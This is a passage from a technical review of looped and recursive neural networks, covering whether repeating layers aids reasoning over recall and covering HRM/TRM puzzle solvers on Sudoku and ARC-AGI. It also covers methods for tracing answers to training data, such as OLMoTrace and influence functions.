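A value of 0 means that looping the shallow model did not help, and 100 means that the looped model did as well as the model with 24 distinct layers. On closed-book questions, for example, the six-layer model scored 4.0% when used once and 8.2% when looped four times, while the 24-layer model scored 11.2%. Looping therefore recovered (8.2 − 4.0) / (11.2 − 4.0) = 58% of the gap. On mathematics, the three scores were 17.7%, 29.8% and 29.3%, so looping recovered 104%.

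| Looped model | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Mathematics | Primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers × 2 | 34 | 37 | 56 | 282 | 131 |
| 8 layers × 3 | 41 | 44 | 72 | 92 | 153 |
| 6 layers × 4 | 44 | 58 | 64 | 104 | 136 |
| 4 layers × 6 | 48 | 52 | 61 | 77 | 133 |
| 12 layers, middle 4 looped | 46 | 94 | 78 | 62 | 176 |

In each of the first four rows, looping recovers less of the gap on closed-book questions than on the other three groups of tasks. Because this pattern holds for four models of different sizes, it is the best evidence from ordinary text that looping helps reasoning more than recall. On mathematics, two of the four models beat the 24-layer model, despite having a half or a quarter of its layers.

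The size of the effect is much less certain. The 282% comes from dividing by the small difference between the 12-layer model's mathematics score of 26.7% and the 24-layer model's 29.3%. If the 24-layer model had scored one point lower, the result would have been about 475%; one point higher, and it would have been about 210%. A difference of one point either way is quite plausible, given that the six-layer model did slightly better on these problems than the eight-layer model.

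The last row of the table conflicts with the general claim. This model has four layers at the start, four in the middle that repeat four times, and four at the end, so it matches the 12-layer model looped twice in both parameters and computation. Yet it recovered 94% of the closed-book gap and only 62% of the mathematics gap, the reverse of the usual pattern. These percentages are based on gaps of about three points, but in raw scores the model was six points behind the fully looped model on mathematics (28.3% against 34.3%) and ahead of it on recall (11.0% against 9.3%). Which layers repeat can therefore matter as much as how many parameters a model has. This layout is also the closest to that of Geiping and colleagues.

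To separate reasoning from general quality, Saunshi and colleagues also compared the 12-layer model used once with its looped version at points in training where both predicted unseen text equally well. The two did about equally well on closed-book questions, but the looped model did better on open-book questions and mathematics. Its advantage there therefore doesn't come only from being a better model of text overall, which supports the idea of an inductive bias. However, the looped model still uses twice as much computation per token.

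### What the reasoning scores consist of

In the mathematics group, the gains came from simpler problems, such as those with a single operation, where the 12-layer model looped twice scored 50.2% and the 24-layer model 40.2%. A model can do well on those by recognising which operation the wording calls for. On MultiArith, a task in the same group whose problems need more than one operation, every model in the main comparison scored below 3%, looped or not.

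The reasoning primitives are more informative because a model can't have memorised the answers. An easy example is "a=1, b=2, c=6, b=?", where the model only has to find b and copy its value. A harder one is "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?", where it has to find that d equals b and then that b equals 2. Each prompt gave five solved examples before the question.

| Model | Direct look-up | One link to follow |
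|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, used once | 19 to 23 | 17 to 18 |
| 4 layers, looped 6 times | 88 to 90 | 25 |
| 24 distinct layers | 71 to 73 | 22 to 24 |

(Each range covers two versions of the puzzle, one worded as mathematics and one as code.)

Looping greatly improved accuracy on the easy puzzles, which only require looking up a value, and the looped model beat the 24-layer model, which has six times as many layers. On the hard puzzles, which have one link to follow, the looped model was hardly better than the 24-layer model, and both failed on about three quarters of them. Averaged over the easy and hard puzzles, the looped model scored 56.9% and the 24-layer model 47.5%, but nearly all of that improvement comes from the easy ones.

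In the controlled tasks, a single layer looped six times learned to follow 32 links in a row. The language model, with four layers and six repeats, usually could not follow even one link. It had enough depth, so either ordinary text did not teach it to chain look-ups or five examples were too few to make it do so. It did learn to find a named item in the prompt and copy what follows. This is a procedure in a modest sense, because it works for names and values the model has never seen.

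The best results did not require a small number of parameters either. Saunshi and colleagues trained an unlooped model to have similar blocks of layers. It kept all its parameters and had the study's highest scores on both mathematics (36.4%) and closed-book questions (12.5%).

### Ouro and its larger rivals

Zhu and colleagues trained two looped models, called Ouro, on far more text: 7.7 trillion tokens. The models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and both run their whole stack of layers four times. The table compares the larger one with two unlooped models, all before any special training for conversation or long reasoning.

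| | Ouro 2.6B, 4 repeats | Qwen3 8B | Gemma3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens (trillions) | 7.7 | 36 | 12 |
| MMLU | 74.6 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
| HellaSwag | 79.7 | 79.6 | 83.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 66.4 | 66.1 | 72.4 |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 80.5 | 77.7 | 78.4 |
| GSM8K | 81.6 | 83.1 | 77.2 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 90.9 | 62.3 | 83.2 |

Ouro performs about as well as both of the other models with far fewer stored parameters. Gao and colleagues object that a model that loops four times should be compared with an unlooped model of about 4 × 2.6 = 10.4 billion parameters, which uses the same amount of computation per token. Gemma3 12B is close to that size, and Ouro scores higher than it on mathematics, hard reasoning and MMLU but lower on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag.

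The most striking result is on MATH500, but the models differ in their training data as well as their design, and Ouro's data was far from standard. In its second training stage, after 6 trillion tokens of mostly web text, about a fifth of the data was specialised mathematical text and another tenth came from collections of instructions with good answers. A later stage drew 90 billion tokens from more than 20 collections of questions with answers, many with the reasoning written out. The team removed material that overlapped with common benchmarks, but the model had still been trained on a very large number of worked solutions before it was tested.

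Unlooped models also differ greatly on this benchmark. Gemma3 4B scored 68.6% on MATH500 and 58.4% on MMLU, while Qwen3 8B, with twice as many parameters, scored 62.3% and 76.6%. A model can evidently be strong in mathematics for its level of knowledge without looping, so the same profile in Ouro is weak evidence about its architecture. An unlooped model trained on Ouro's data would help to show whether looping explains the profile, but the benchmark tables do not include one.

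Zhu and colleagues then trained both models further on 8.3 million examples, mostly worked solutions in mathematics and code. The resulting models, called Ouro-Thinking, write out long reasoning before they answer. The larger one scored 76.4% on OlympiadBench, compared with 75.3% for Qwen3 8B. On the 2025 AIME competition, it scored 50.3%, compared with 66.7% for Qwen3 8B.

### Beyond the trained number of repeats

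Some looped networks solved longer maze and fact-chaining problems when they ran for more repeats than in training. The Ouro team also ran their models for more repeats than in training, up to eight. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Repeats | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 2.6B before further training | 51.6 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
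| OlympiadBench, 1.4B-Thinking | 2.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 66.8 |
| OlympiadBench, 2.6B-Thinking | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 57.6 | 39.3 |
| AIME 2025, 2.6B-Thinking | 2.0 | 40.7 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 46.0 | 38.0 | 24.3 |

Most of the improvement up to four repeats, the number used in training, comes with the second. After that the scores level off, and from the fifth or sixth repeat they fall. Only the smaller Thinking model gained from a fifth repeat, by less than one point. The decline is mild on MMLU but severe on OlympiadBench for the larger Thinking model, which lost nearly half its score. One plausible reason is that MMLU needs only a single choice, while small errors at each token can add up over a long written solution.

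If the loop had learned to carry out one more step of reasoning per repeat and to leave finished answers unchanged, its performance would hold steady on easy problems and perhaps improve on hard ones, rather than decline. But the team, which had begun training Ouro with eight repeats, halved the number because training became unstable, and the model never trained with more than four after the first 3 trillion tokens. The decline therefore shows that this model's repeats are not interchangeable steps, but it leaves open whether other training could make them so.

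Training with a varying number of repeats, as Geiping and colleagues did, does not clearly solve the problem. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) found that in models trained this way, the benefit of extra repeats levelled off at about the average number used in training.

### What one more repeat is worth

The same paper also trained 116 small models and fitted a formula to the results, which leaves less to chance than comparing a few finished models. All the models in this main set have an effective depth of 20 layers, counting repeats. The unlooped ones have 20 distinct layers. The others have two layers at the start, two at the end and a middle block that runs two, four or eight times to make up the other 16. Models of the same width therefore do almost the same computation per token, but those with more repeats have fewer parameters.

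The formula is an example of a scaling law, which predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training text:

```
L = E + A × (N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^(-α) + B × D^(-β)
```

L is the prediction loss, the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. N_once is the number of parameters used once, N_rec the number in the repeated block, r the number of repeats and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The researchers fit the other constants, and the one that matters here is the exponent φ.

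If φ were 0, repeating the block would not improve the model's text predictions. If φ were 1, a block repeated four times would be as good as four distinct blocks. The fitted value is 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

A model with four repeats stores eight layers and runs four of them four times each. Each repeated layer counts as 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 layers, so the model is worth about 4 + 4 × 1.9 = 11.6 layers, or 58% of a 20-layer model. If the unlooped model has 1 billion parameters, the looped one has about 410 million. It predicts text as well as an unlooped model with 580 million parameters but takes as much compute to train as the one with 1 billion.

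On ordinary text, the same-parameter and same-compute comparisons gave opposite results, which fits an exponent between 0 and 1. The researchers checked this with a pair of models trained with about 20 times the largest budget in the main set. The model with four repeats had a loss 0.061 higher than the other model's, or about 6% higher perplexity, in line with the results from the smaller models.

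The value of φ depends on how the model is built and trained. It rose to 0.65 when the researchers passed several parallel copies of the state between repeats and had the model learn to mix them. It fell to 0.38 with a common shortcut, which Geiping and colleagues also used, where only the last few repeats receive direct corrections during training. The shortcut saves computation that can go into training on more text. With it, the loss fell, meaning the model predicted text better, even though each repeat became less useful.

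The results by type of task matter more than the overall loss for judging whether the models learned general procedures. The researchers measured the loss on the correct answers to 18 benchmarks, many of which Saunshi and colleagues also used. The table shows how much worse the looped model did than the other model in the large pair.

| Type of task | Extra loss with four repeats |
|---|---|
| Questions about stored facts | +0.081 |
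| Reading comprehension | +0.050 |
| Mathematics word problems | +0.028 |
| Reasoning primitives | −0.005 |

Saunshi and colleagues found the same order in their fully looped models, where performance fell most on stored facts and did not fall on reasoning primitives. They found a different order when only the middle layers repeated, although the models discussed here also loop only their middle layers. The reversal in their table may therefore have been due to chance, since the gaps were small.

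But each model in the large pair was trained only once. In the main set, the researchers repeated the best models at the largest budget with three random seeds. Looped models clearly did worse on stored facts, while the differences on mathematics and reasoning primitives were no larger than those between seeds. The researchers call the link between their exponent and reasoning unresolved. Their results support the view that looping hurts reasoning less than recall, but do not reproduce the finding that a looped model can beat an unlooped one that uses the same computation.

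### When arithmetic is not the limit

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* holds the number of arithmetic operations fixed, but engineers may be more limited by other things, such as machine time, memory or text.

Gao and colleagues kept the time per training step fixed. They started from an unlooped mixture-of-experts model with 48 layers and 30 billion parameters. In this design, each token passes through only a few of many alternative feed-forward parts, so the model uses about 3 billion parameters per token. They halved the number of layers and ran each one twice. This halves the memory needed for intermediate results during training, so each chip can process twice as many sequences at once, which is more efficient. They used the time saved to make the model wider and a little deeper, until a training step took as long as in the original. The resulting model, Loopie-20B-A2B, has 27 layers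 and 20 billion parameters, and uses 2 billion of them per token.

They report that Loopie substantially outperforms unlooped models trained with the same compute budget, which they measure as training time on the same hardware. They estimate that Loopie's layers do about 1.42 times as much arithmetic as those of the original. Time is a sensible measure for someone paying for the machines, and the result shows that looping can be useful in practice. It does not contradict an exponent below 1, because that exponent assumes equal arithmetic. It is also weak evidence about whether the model learns general procedures, since a model that does 42% more work could do better for many reasons.

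They also say that the 3.5-billion-parameter model of Geiping and colleagues should be compared with an unlooped model of 3.5 × 32 = 112 billion parameters. That figure is too high, because only the core of the looped model repeats. A fair comparison would use about 50 billion parameters when the model is answering and, by Geiping and colleagues' estimate, about 32 billion in training.

When training text is limited, a model with fewer parameters is less likely to overfit, and Zhu and colleagues give this as one reason to loop. Their own training doesn't test this, because they used only 4.4 trillion of the 6.4 trillion tokens in their main collection of web text.

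Another option is to add loops to a model already trained without them. This would be informative because the looped and unlooped versions would start with the same stored facts. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* lists this method among those whose effect on the exponent nobody has yet measured with this formula.

If looping mainly reduces how much knowledge a model stores, a separate store might make up for it. Geiping and colleagues suggest that a mixture of experts is good at storing and retrieving information, that a loop is good at learning patterns of reasoning, and that future models may combine them. Loopie combines them. Such a model would no longer have few parameters, so if it reasoned well, the repetition would have to be the reason.

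### What prediction loss can show about procedures

Although prediction loss is a good measure of how well a model uses its parameters and computation overall, it is a poor measure of whether the model has learned a particular procedure, because it averages over all tokens and few tokens depend on that procedure.

A looped model could learn several procedures that an unlooped model lacks and still have a higher average loss. Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of a multi-step calculation. A model that has learned the procedure gives the right result a probability of 0.9, and one that hasn't gives it 0.1. The first model's loss is lower by ln 9 ≈ 2.2 on those tokens, but by only 0.0022 averaged over all tokens. This difference would be hard to detect, because the loss of identical models varied by about 0.001 to 0.003 in the experiments with three random seeds. The looped model with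 four repeats had a loss about 0.05 higher than the unlooped one, more than 20 times the benefit of the procedure in this example.

A lower loss is equally ambiguous, since stored facts, heuristics and general methods all reduce it. Loss on the answers to mathematics problems is less ambiguous, but a remembered answer still lowers it as much as a calculated one. Of the tasks in these studies, the variable puzzles come closest to ruling out recall. On these puzzles, looping clearly helps models look up a value, but helps little or not at all with following a link to the next one.

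## What do small recursive puzzle solvers show?

Ordinary text makes it hard to separate what a model has stored from what it can work out. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small looped networks from random parameters on puzzles alone, such as Sudokus, mazes and coloured grids, so the networks have no general knowledge to draw on. These networks combine a few million parameters with hundreds of layers of effective depth, which is why people cite them in support of the 2025 claim. Because puzzle collections are not standard data, the networks can help show whether using a lot of computation with few parameters favours procedures, but not whether models would learn any from ordinary text.

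### The puzzles and the models

The best-known puzzles come from ARC-AGI, a benchmark that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, usually three. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by filling every enclosed area with one colour. The solver gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular one. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version, ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 is harder, but at least two members of the public solved each of its tasks.

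In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters. It has two blocks of four layers each. One block updates a "low-level" state twice, then the other updates a "high-level" state once. Each pass through the model runs this sequence twice, and the model makes up to 16 passes, so its effective depth is up to 384 layers (4 layers × 3 updates × 2 sequences × 16 passes).

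Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified this into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single network of two layers with 5 to 7 million parameters in its main versions. It keeps the question x, a current answer y and a working state z:

```
repeat 16 times:
    repeat 3 times:
        repeat 6 times:
            z = net(x, y, z)     update the working state
        y = net(y, z)            revise the answer
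    read off the answer from y
```

Each of the 16 rounds applies 2 × 7 × 3 = 42 layers. In training, the model gets feedback on its answer after every round, and the next round starts from the latest y and z. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved.

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 27M | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
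| HRM | 27M | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 7M | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 5M or 19M | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

Models train on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, each in 1,000 shuffled versions, and are tested on about 423,000 different puzzles, so memorised answers can't explain these scores. But the loop isn't enough by itself, since the version of TRM that does best on Sudokus solves none of the mazes.

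### What the ARC Prize audit found

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM on hidden tasks in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, compared with 41% on the public ones. The two sets may differ in difficulty, and ARC Prize would have expected a model that had overfitted to the public tasks to score about 10% or less on the hidden ones. On the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, HRM scored 2%.

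The hierarchy in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) contributed little to its performance. An ordinary transformer with as many parameters, trained the same way, came within about 5 points of HRM without any tuning and with less computation. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) later found in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that a looped transformer with a single state slightly outperformed HRM on Sudokus.

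Repeated passes during training mattered much more. Training with two passes instead of one raised accuracy by 13 points, and training with eight doubled it. A model trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only one when answering still beat a model trained with one pass by more than 15 points. Allowing more passes when answering added much less. Most of the benefit on ARC therefore seems to come from the parameters that this kind of training produces. This is weak evidence that the model works through a puzzle step by step when it answers.

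Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found something similar in one trained TRM. It scored 38.25% after the first recursion step and 40.5% after the fourth, and running it for six steps did not change the score.

Altered copies of the tasks, with rotated, reflected or recoloured grids, were also essential in training. HRM was trained on 1,000 copies per task, but the audit found that 300 worked almost as well. When answering, both models solve many altered versions of a puzzle, reverse the alterations in the results and choose the final answer by vote. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that TRM scored 29.25% using the original version alone and 40% with a vote over 1,000 versions, so more than a quarter of its score depends on voting.

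### Learning a rule or fitting a task

A person taking an ARC test works out the rule on the spot from the example pairs. For HRM and TRM, the training data include the example pairs of the evaluation tasks, each as a separate exercise. Every exercise has a code that identifies its task and version. At the test, the model receives the new grid and the code, but not the examples. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that the code is the only connection between that grid and the examples.

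This does not leak the answers, because the correct test grids are not in the training data. The model may even have learned a real procedure, since its rule works on a grid it has never seen. But the procedure is specific to one task, and training fitted it into the parameters beforehand. A meta-strategy would be a way to acquire a new procedure from a few examples. In this setup, the training algorithm does this, rather than the network as it answers.

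To test how much training on some tasks improves accuracy on others, the ARC Prize team removed 560 tasks from training and kept only the 400 evaluation tasks. Accuracy fell from 41% to 31%, so most of the score did not depend on the removed tasks. Training on some of the 400 could still have improved accuracy on the rest. Chollet and colleagues report that CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters, still solves 20% when it trains on a single task at a time, which rules out any benefit from other tasks.

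When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the correct identity code with a blank or random one, TRM's accuracy fell from 40% to zero. They suggest that the code retrieves a task-specific program, which the shared network then carries out. The drop is limited evidence of memorisation, because without the right code the model has no information about which rule to apply, and even a perfect reasoner would fail if it saw only the test grid.

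A more informative test is to keep a trained network fixed and fit only new codes for unseen tasks. McGovern (2025) did this with a TRM in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, and the model solved almost none of the tasks. Training the whole network further worked better, reaching 6.67% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The shared network evidently had no ready set of operations that a new code could use, although the test was hard because the network was trained on ARC-AGI-1 and the new tasks came from ARC-AGI-2. Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*, report that with redesigned codes, training just 512 parameters is enough to adapt a fixed network to an unseen puzzle.

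The codes also make "tiny" misleading. Zhao and colleagues counted about 876,000 combinations of task and version in a typical ARC-AGI-1 setup, each with its own 512 trainable numbers, for a total of 448 million parameters. That is 64 times as many as in the TRM network. On ARC, these models combine a small repeated network with a very large table of codes. The Sudoku and maze models have no such table, so their results are better evidence of what models with few parameters can do.

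Much of the table is unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues built each code from separate parts for the puzzle, the rotation and the colours, plus a small remainder. This cut the table from 449 million to 30 million parameters, and accuracy rose from 78.5% to 80.7%. Both versions trained on extra examples made by programs. Without those examples, the version with the full table scored 60.0%. The programs follow the rules of the public training tasks, not those of the evaluation tasks, so the gain from the extra examples suggests more transfer between tasks than the audit found.

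A strong score also doesn't require a loop. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, a 2025 paper that treats each task as turning one image into another, reports a score of 54.5% on ARC-AGI-1 with an 18-million-parameter vision model. That model also trains on the examples of each new task before answering.

### Sudden answers and wrong resting points

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied how HRM solves Sudokus. They began with very easy ones, made by removing one row or one digit from a finished grid. HRM reached and kept the right answer only about 75% of the time. Sometimes it found the answer and then changed it to a wrong one, and sometimes it never found the answer although only one cell was blank.

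A general method for solving Sudokus should work on a puzzle with one blank cell, so HRM had not fully learned such a method. Ren and Liu trace the failure to the training puzzles, which were all extremely hard. When they added copies of these puzzles with some blanks filled in, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared, and accuracy on the hard test puzzles rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. The network could evidently learn to keep a correct answer, but its original training had given it too little practice.

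On hard puzzles, the average error falls smoothly from pass to pass. But on any single puzzle, the error drops quickly at first, stays level for many passes and then, if the model succeeds, falls to zero almost at once.

Sometimes the internal state stops changing from one pass to the next while the answer is still wrong. Ren and Liu examined these resting points by counting conflicts, meaning extra copies of a digit in a row, column or box. A row with two 5s adds one conflict. In one example, the wrong resting point had fewer conflicts than the states around it. On the way from there to the solution, the count rose slightly, then fell to zero, so a process that only reduced conflicts would get stuck. Ren and Liu do not claim that HRM works by minimising this count. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) gives computer-assisted proofs for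 51 selected cases in small models of 4×4 Sudokus. In each case, a wrong resting point exists and disappears when the input changes far enough.

If a model gets stuck in different places on different attempts, more varied attempts should help. Ren and Liu varied the attempts by relabelling the digits, for example exchanging all the 3s and 7s, and by using ten versions of the model saved at different times in training. They took the most common answer among the runs that had stopped on their own. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved.

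| Training | One attempt | Ten saved models | Relabelled digits | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard puzzles only | 55.0 | 64.2 | 73.2 | 85.4 |
| With easier copies | 59.9 | 79.3 | 78.4 | 96.9 |

### Is guessing the opposite of reasoning?

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM's behaviour resembles "guessing" more than "reasoning". It doesn't approach the solution gradually, and it does better with more attempts, which they think should help a careful reasoner less.

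HRM's guesses can't be random, because its attempts succeed more than half the time on puzzles it has never seen. There are 9⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, ways to fill a grid with 50 blank cells, so even billions of random attempts would almost certainly fail.

Trial and error can also be a general procedure. A standard computer method for Sudoku fills a blank cell with a possible digit, continues until it reaches a contradiction, then goes back and tries another digit. Given enough time, it solves any valid Sudoku. Someone tracking only the number of wrong cells might see no progress for a long time and then a sudden solution. More attempts can also help a careful procedure, because voting among the answers corrects random slips. Sudden answers and gains from voting therefore can't be used to tell guessing from reasoning.

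The relabelling result is better evidence against a full procedure. The rules of Sudoku treat all digits alike, so a solver that had fully learned them would do equally well however the digits were relabelled. HRM's success on a given puzzle depends on the labels, which suggests that it relies on heuristics tied to particular digits. Unlike the computer method, it also has no reliable way to leave a dead end. In their experiment, Ren and Liu supplied the new attempts and the vote. The complete system searches well, but the network alone is closer to a strong heuristic inside that search.

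Some recursive networks can continue the search without such help. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two trained TRMs on 1,000 hard Sudokus for 512 rounds instead of the usual 16. The share solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for the TRM with attention, and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the one without. In more than two thirds of the apparent failures, the network had not finished computing. Almost every solved puzzle stayed solved. The Ouro language models, by contrast, lost accuracy when run for twice as many repeats as in training.

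In the unsolved cases, TRM's state kept changing, whereas Ren and Liu had often seen HRM's state settle on a wrong answer. The two studies used different models, so both findings can be right. Krishna and colleagues also found that solutions appear suddenly. In the model with attention, the state that holds the answer changed more in the solving round than in any earlier round for 99.3% of the puzzles solved late. The extra rounds clearly help, but a long search that eventually comes across the solution would look much the same as steady hidden progress.

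Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM as refining a solution while taking the puzzle's constraints into account. When they moved the high-level state from a later pass into an earlier one, accuracy rose slightly. When they froze that state from an early pass onwards, the share of cells the model got right fell by 9.1 percentage points. So on average, the passes build on one another. This is compatible with sudden answers on individual puzzles, since Ren and Liu also saw smooth improvement when averaging across puzzles.

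### Do few parameters prevent memorising?

Jolicoeur-Martineau found that TRM solved more puzzles with fewer parameters at roughly equal computation, a comparison that was missing for the language model of Geiping and colleagues. The two-layer network solved 87.4% of the test Sudokus. A four-layer version with half as many updates of the working state had twice the parameters and about the same effective depth (48 layers per round against 42), but solved only 79.5%. Using separate networks for y and z also doubled the parameters, and accuracy fell to 82.4%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger networks overfitted to the 1,000 training puzzles, but has no theory to back this. A different design can make good use of a larger network, since *Solve the Loop* (2026) reports 91.4% with 27 million parameters for a model trained to settle into a stable state.

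A small network can still overfit badly. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, trained TRM on the same Sudokus. Its test accuracy peaked at 88.3% and fell to 77.3% by the end of training, while its accuracy on the training puzzles kept rising. They also built a version with one state and one loop, in which parts of the state change at different speeds and only the slow parts determine the answer. Its final test accuracy was 91.2%. Without the slow parts, it got 99.3% of the training puzzles right but only 55.0% of the test puzzles. Both versions had about 5 million parameters and used the same amount of computation.

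The network's small size alone does little to rule out memorisation. There are about 6.7 × 10²¹ finished Sudoku grids, so one solution takes about 72 bits, and the 1,000 original solutions take about 72,000 bits. By a rough estimate of 2 bits per parameter, the network could store about 10 million bits. Storing all million shuffled versions separately would take about 72 million bits, more than the network could hold, but the shuffles follow simple rules that a network can exploit.

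Training on more puzzles makes a larger difference. When Glass and colleagues trained another small looped network, the Recursive Stem Model, on the 1,000 puzzles, it solved about 20% of the test set. Its developer had reported 97.5% after training it on 3.8 million different puzzles and running extra repeats at test time.

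## Can the training data show where an answer came from?

Researchers can inspect a puzzle solver's whole training set, but a language model may learn from trillions of tokens. Those may include the exact answer it gives, a worked solution to a similar problem, or neither. If a model answers "36 + 59 =" correctly, researchers can search the training text for "36 + 59 = 95" to find out where the answer came from. They can also estimate how much each training document raised the probability of 95, or remove some documents, retrain the model and see whether it still gets the sum right.

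Retraining the model without certain documents is the only direct test of whether they mattered, but it takes a new training run for every group of documents. The other methods take less compute and can help researchers choose which documents to remove.

### Searching for matching text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool for the OLMo models, whose training data are public. For the largest of these models, the tool covers 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. Its index sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the text that follows, so a computer can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. The tool finds the matching passages for a typical reply of about 460 tokens in about 4.5 seconds.

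In one example, OLMo correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME competition. One line of its solution, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things out of 10, appears word for word in the training data. But the line is only one step, and the model still had to recognise that the problem called for it. A model that could do the calculation would have written the same line without having seen it. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer.

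Failing to find a match doesn't rule out recall either. A search for "36 + 59 = 95" misses "thirty-six and fifty-nine make ninety-five". *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) compared passages by meaning and found reworded or equivalent versions of many benchmark problems in Olmo 3's training data. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of them. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code and found that renaming variables is enough to break up a match.

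### Estimating a document's influence

An influence function estimates how an answer would change if one document were missing from the training data. It uses two lists of numbers, called gradients, with one entry for each parameter. The list g describes how the model's error on the document would change if each parameter rose slightly. The list q does the same for its error on the answer. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, give the estimate in this form:

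```
increase in error without the document  ≈  (1/N) × q^T H^-1 g
```

N is the number of items in the training data. Without H, we calculate the product of q and g by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a model has two parameters and q = (2, 1). A document with g = (3, 1) scores 2×3 + 1×1 = 7, so learning it made the answer more likely. A document with g = (1, −2) scores 0, so learning it made no difference. One with g = (−2, −1) scores −5, so learning it made the answer less likely.

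H, the Hessian, describes how the gradients change as the parameters move. It corrects for the rest of the training data, since parameters differ in how much changing them affects other predictions. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. A common method treats the layers as independent and leaves out the attention parameters.

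The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which is rarely true of language models. Dai and colleagues therefore interpret a document's score as a measure of how much the finished model would respond to giving that document slightly more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of what retraining would do. A document that strongly affected the model early in training could have a low score by the end.

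### Documents that show a method

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to compare reasoning with recall. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Ranking all the training text for one question would take about as much computation as training the model, so they ranked only a sample of 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens.

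Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the highest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions, for which it wrote out its steps. The reasoning questions asked for two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or the solution of a simple equation.

The researchers then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question. With the smaller model, they found the answers to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. With the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%.

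For the slope questions, many influential documents showed the method instead. One was a short program that calculates (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1). For the points (1, 2) and (3, 8), this gives 6 / 2 = 3, and the program is useful even if those points appear nowhere in the training text. The top 100 documents included the method, as code or a formula, for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

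Ruis and colleagues found that documents that influenced a model's answer to one reasoning question also tended to influence its answers to others of the same type. This was not true of most factual questions, and it was mostly not true of similar-looking questions that needed no reasoning. They conclude that the models apply procedural knowledge from many documents rather than simply retrieving answers.

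The absence of answers from the top-ranked documents is the weaker part of this evidence, because a document can't rank highly if it isn't in the sample. The researchers searched part of the sample outside the top 500 and found the results of individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a complete answer for only one. For the slope and equation questions, they found the results of only three steps.

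The similarity in scores between questions of the same type is harder to explain by recall. However, the scores measured influence on the written steps as well as the final number, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the similarity comes from how the steps are formatted. A document may therefore score highly because it taught the model how to present a slope calculation.

Code was over-represented among the influential documents for all the reasoning tasks. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) extends the method to fine-tuning, a later stage of training on selected examples, and likewise finds that difficult code examples, as well as difficult mathematics examples, strongly influence mathematical reasoning.

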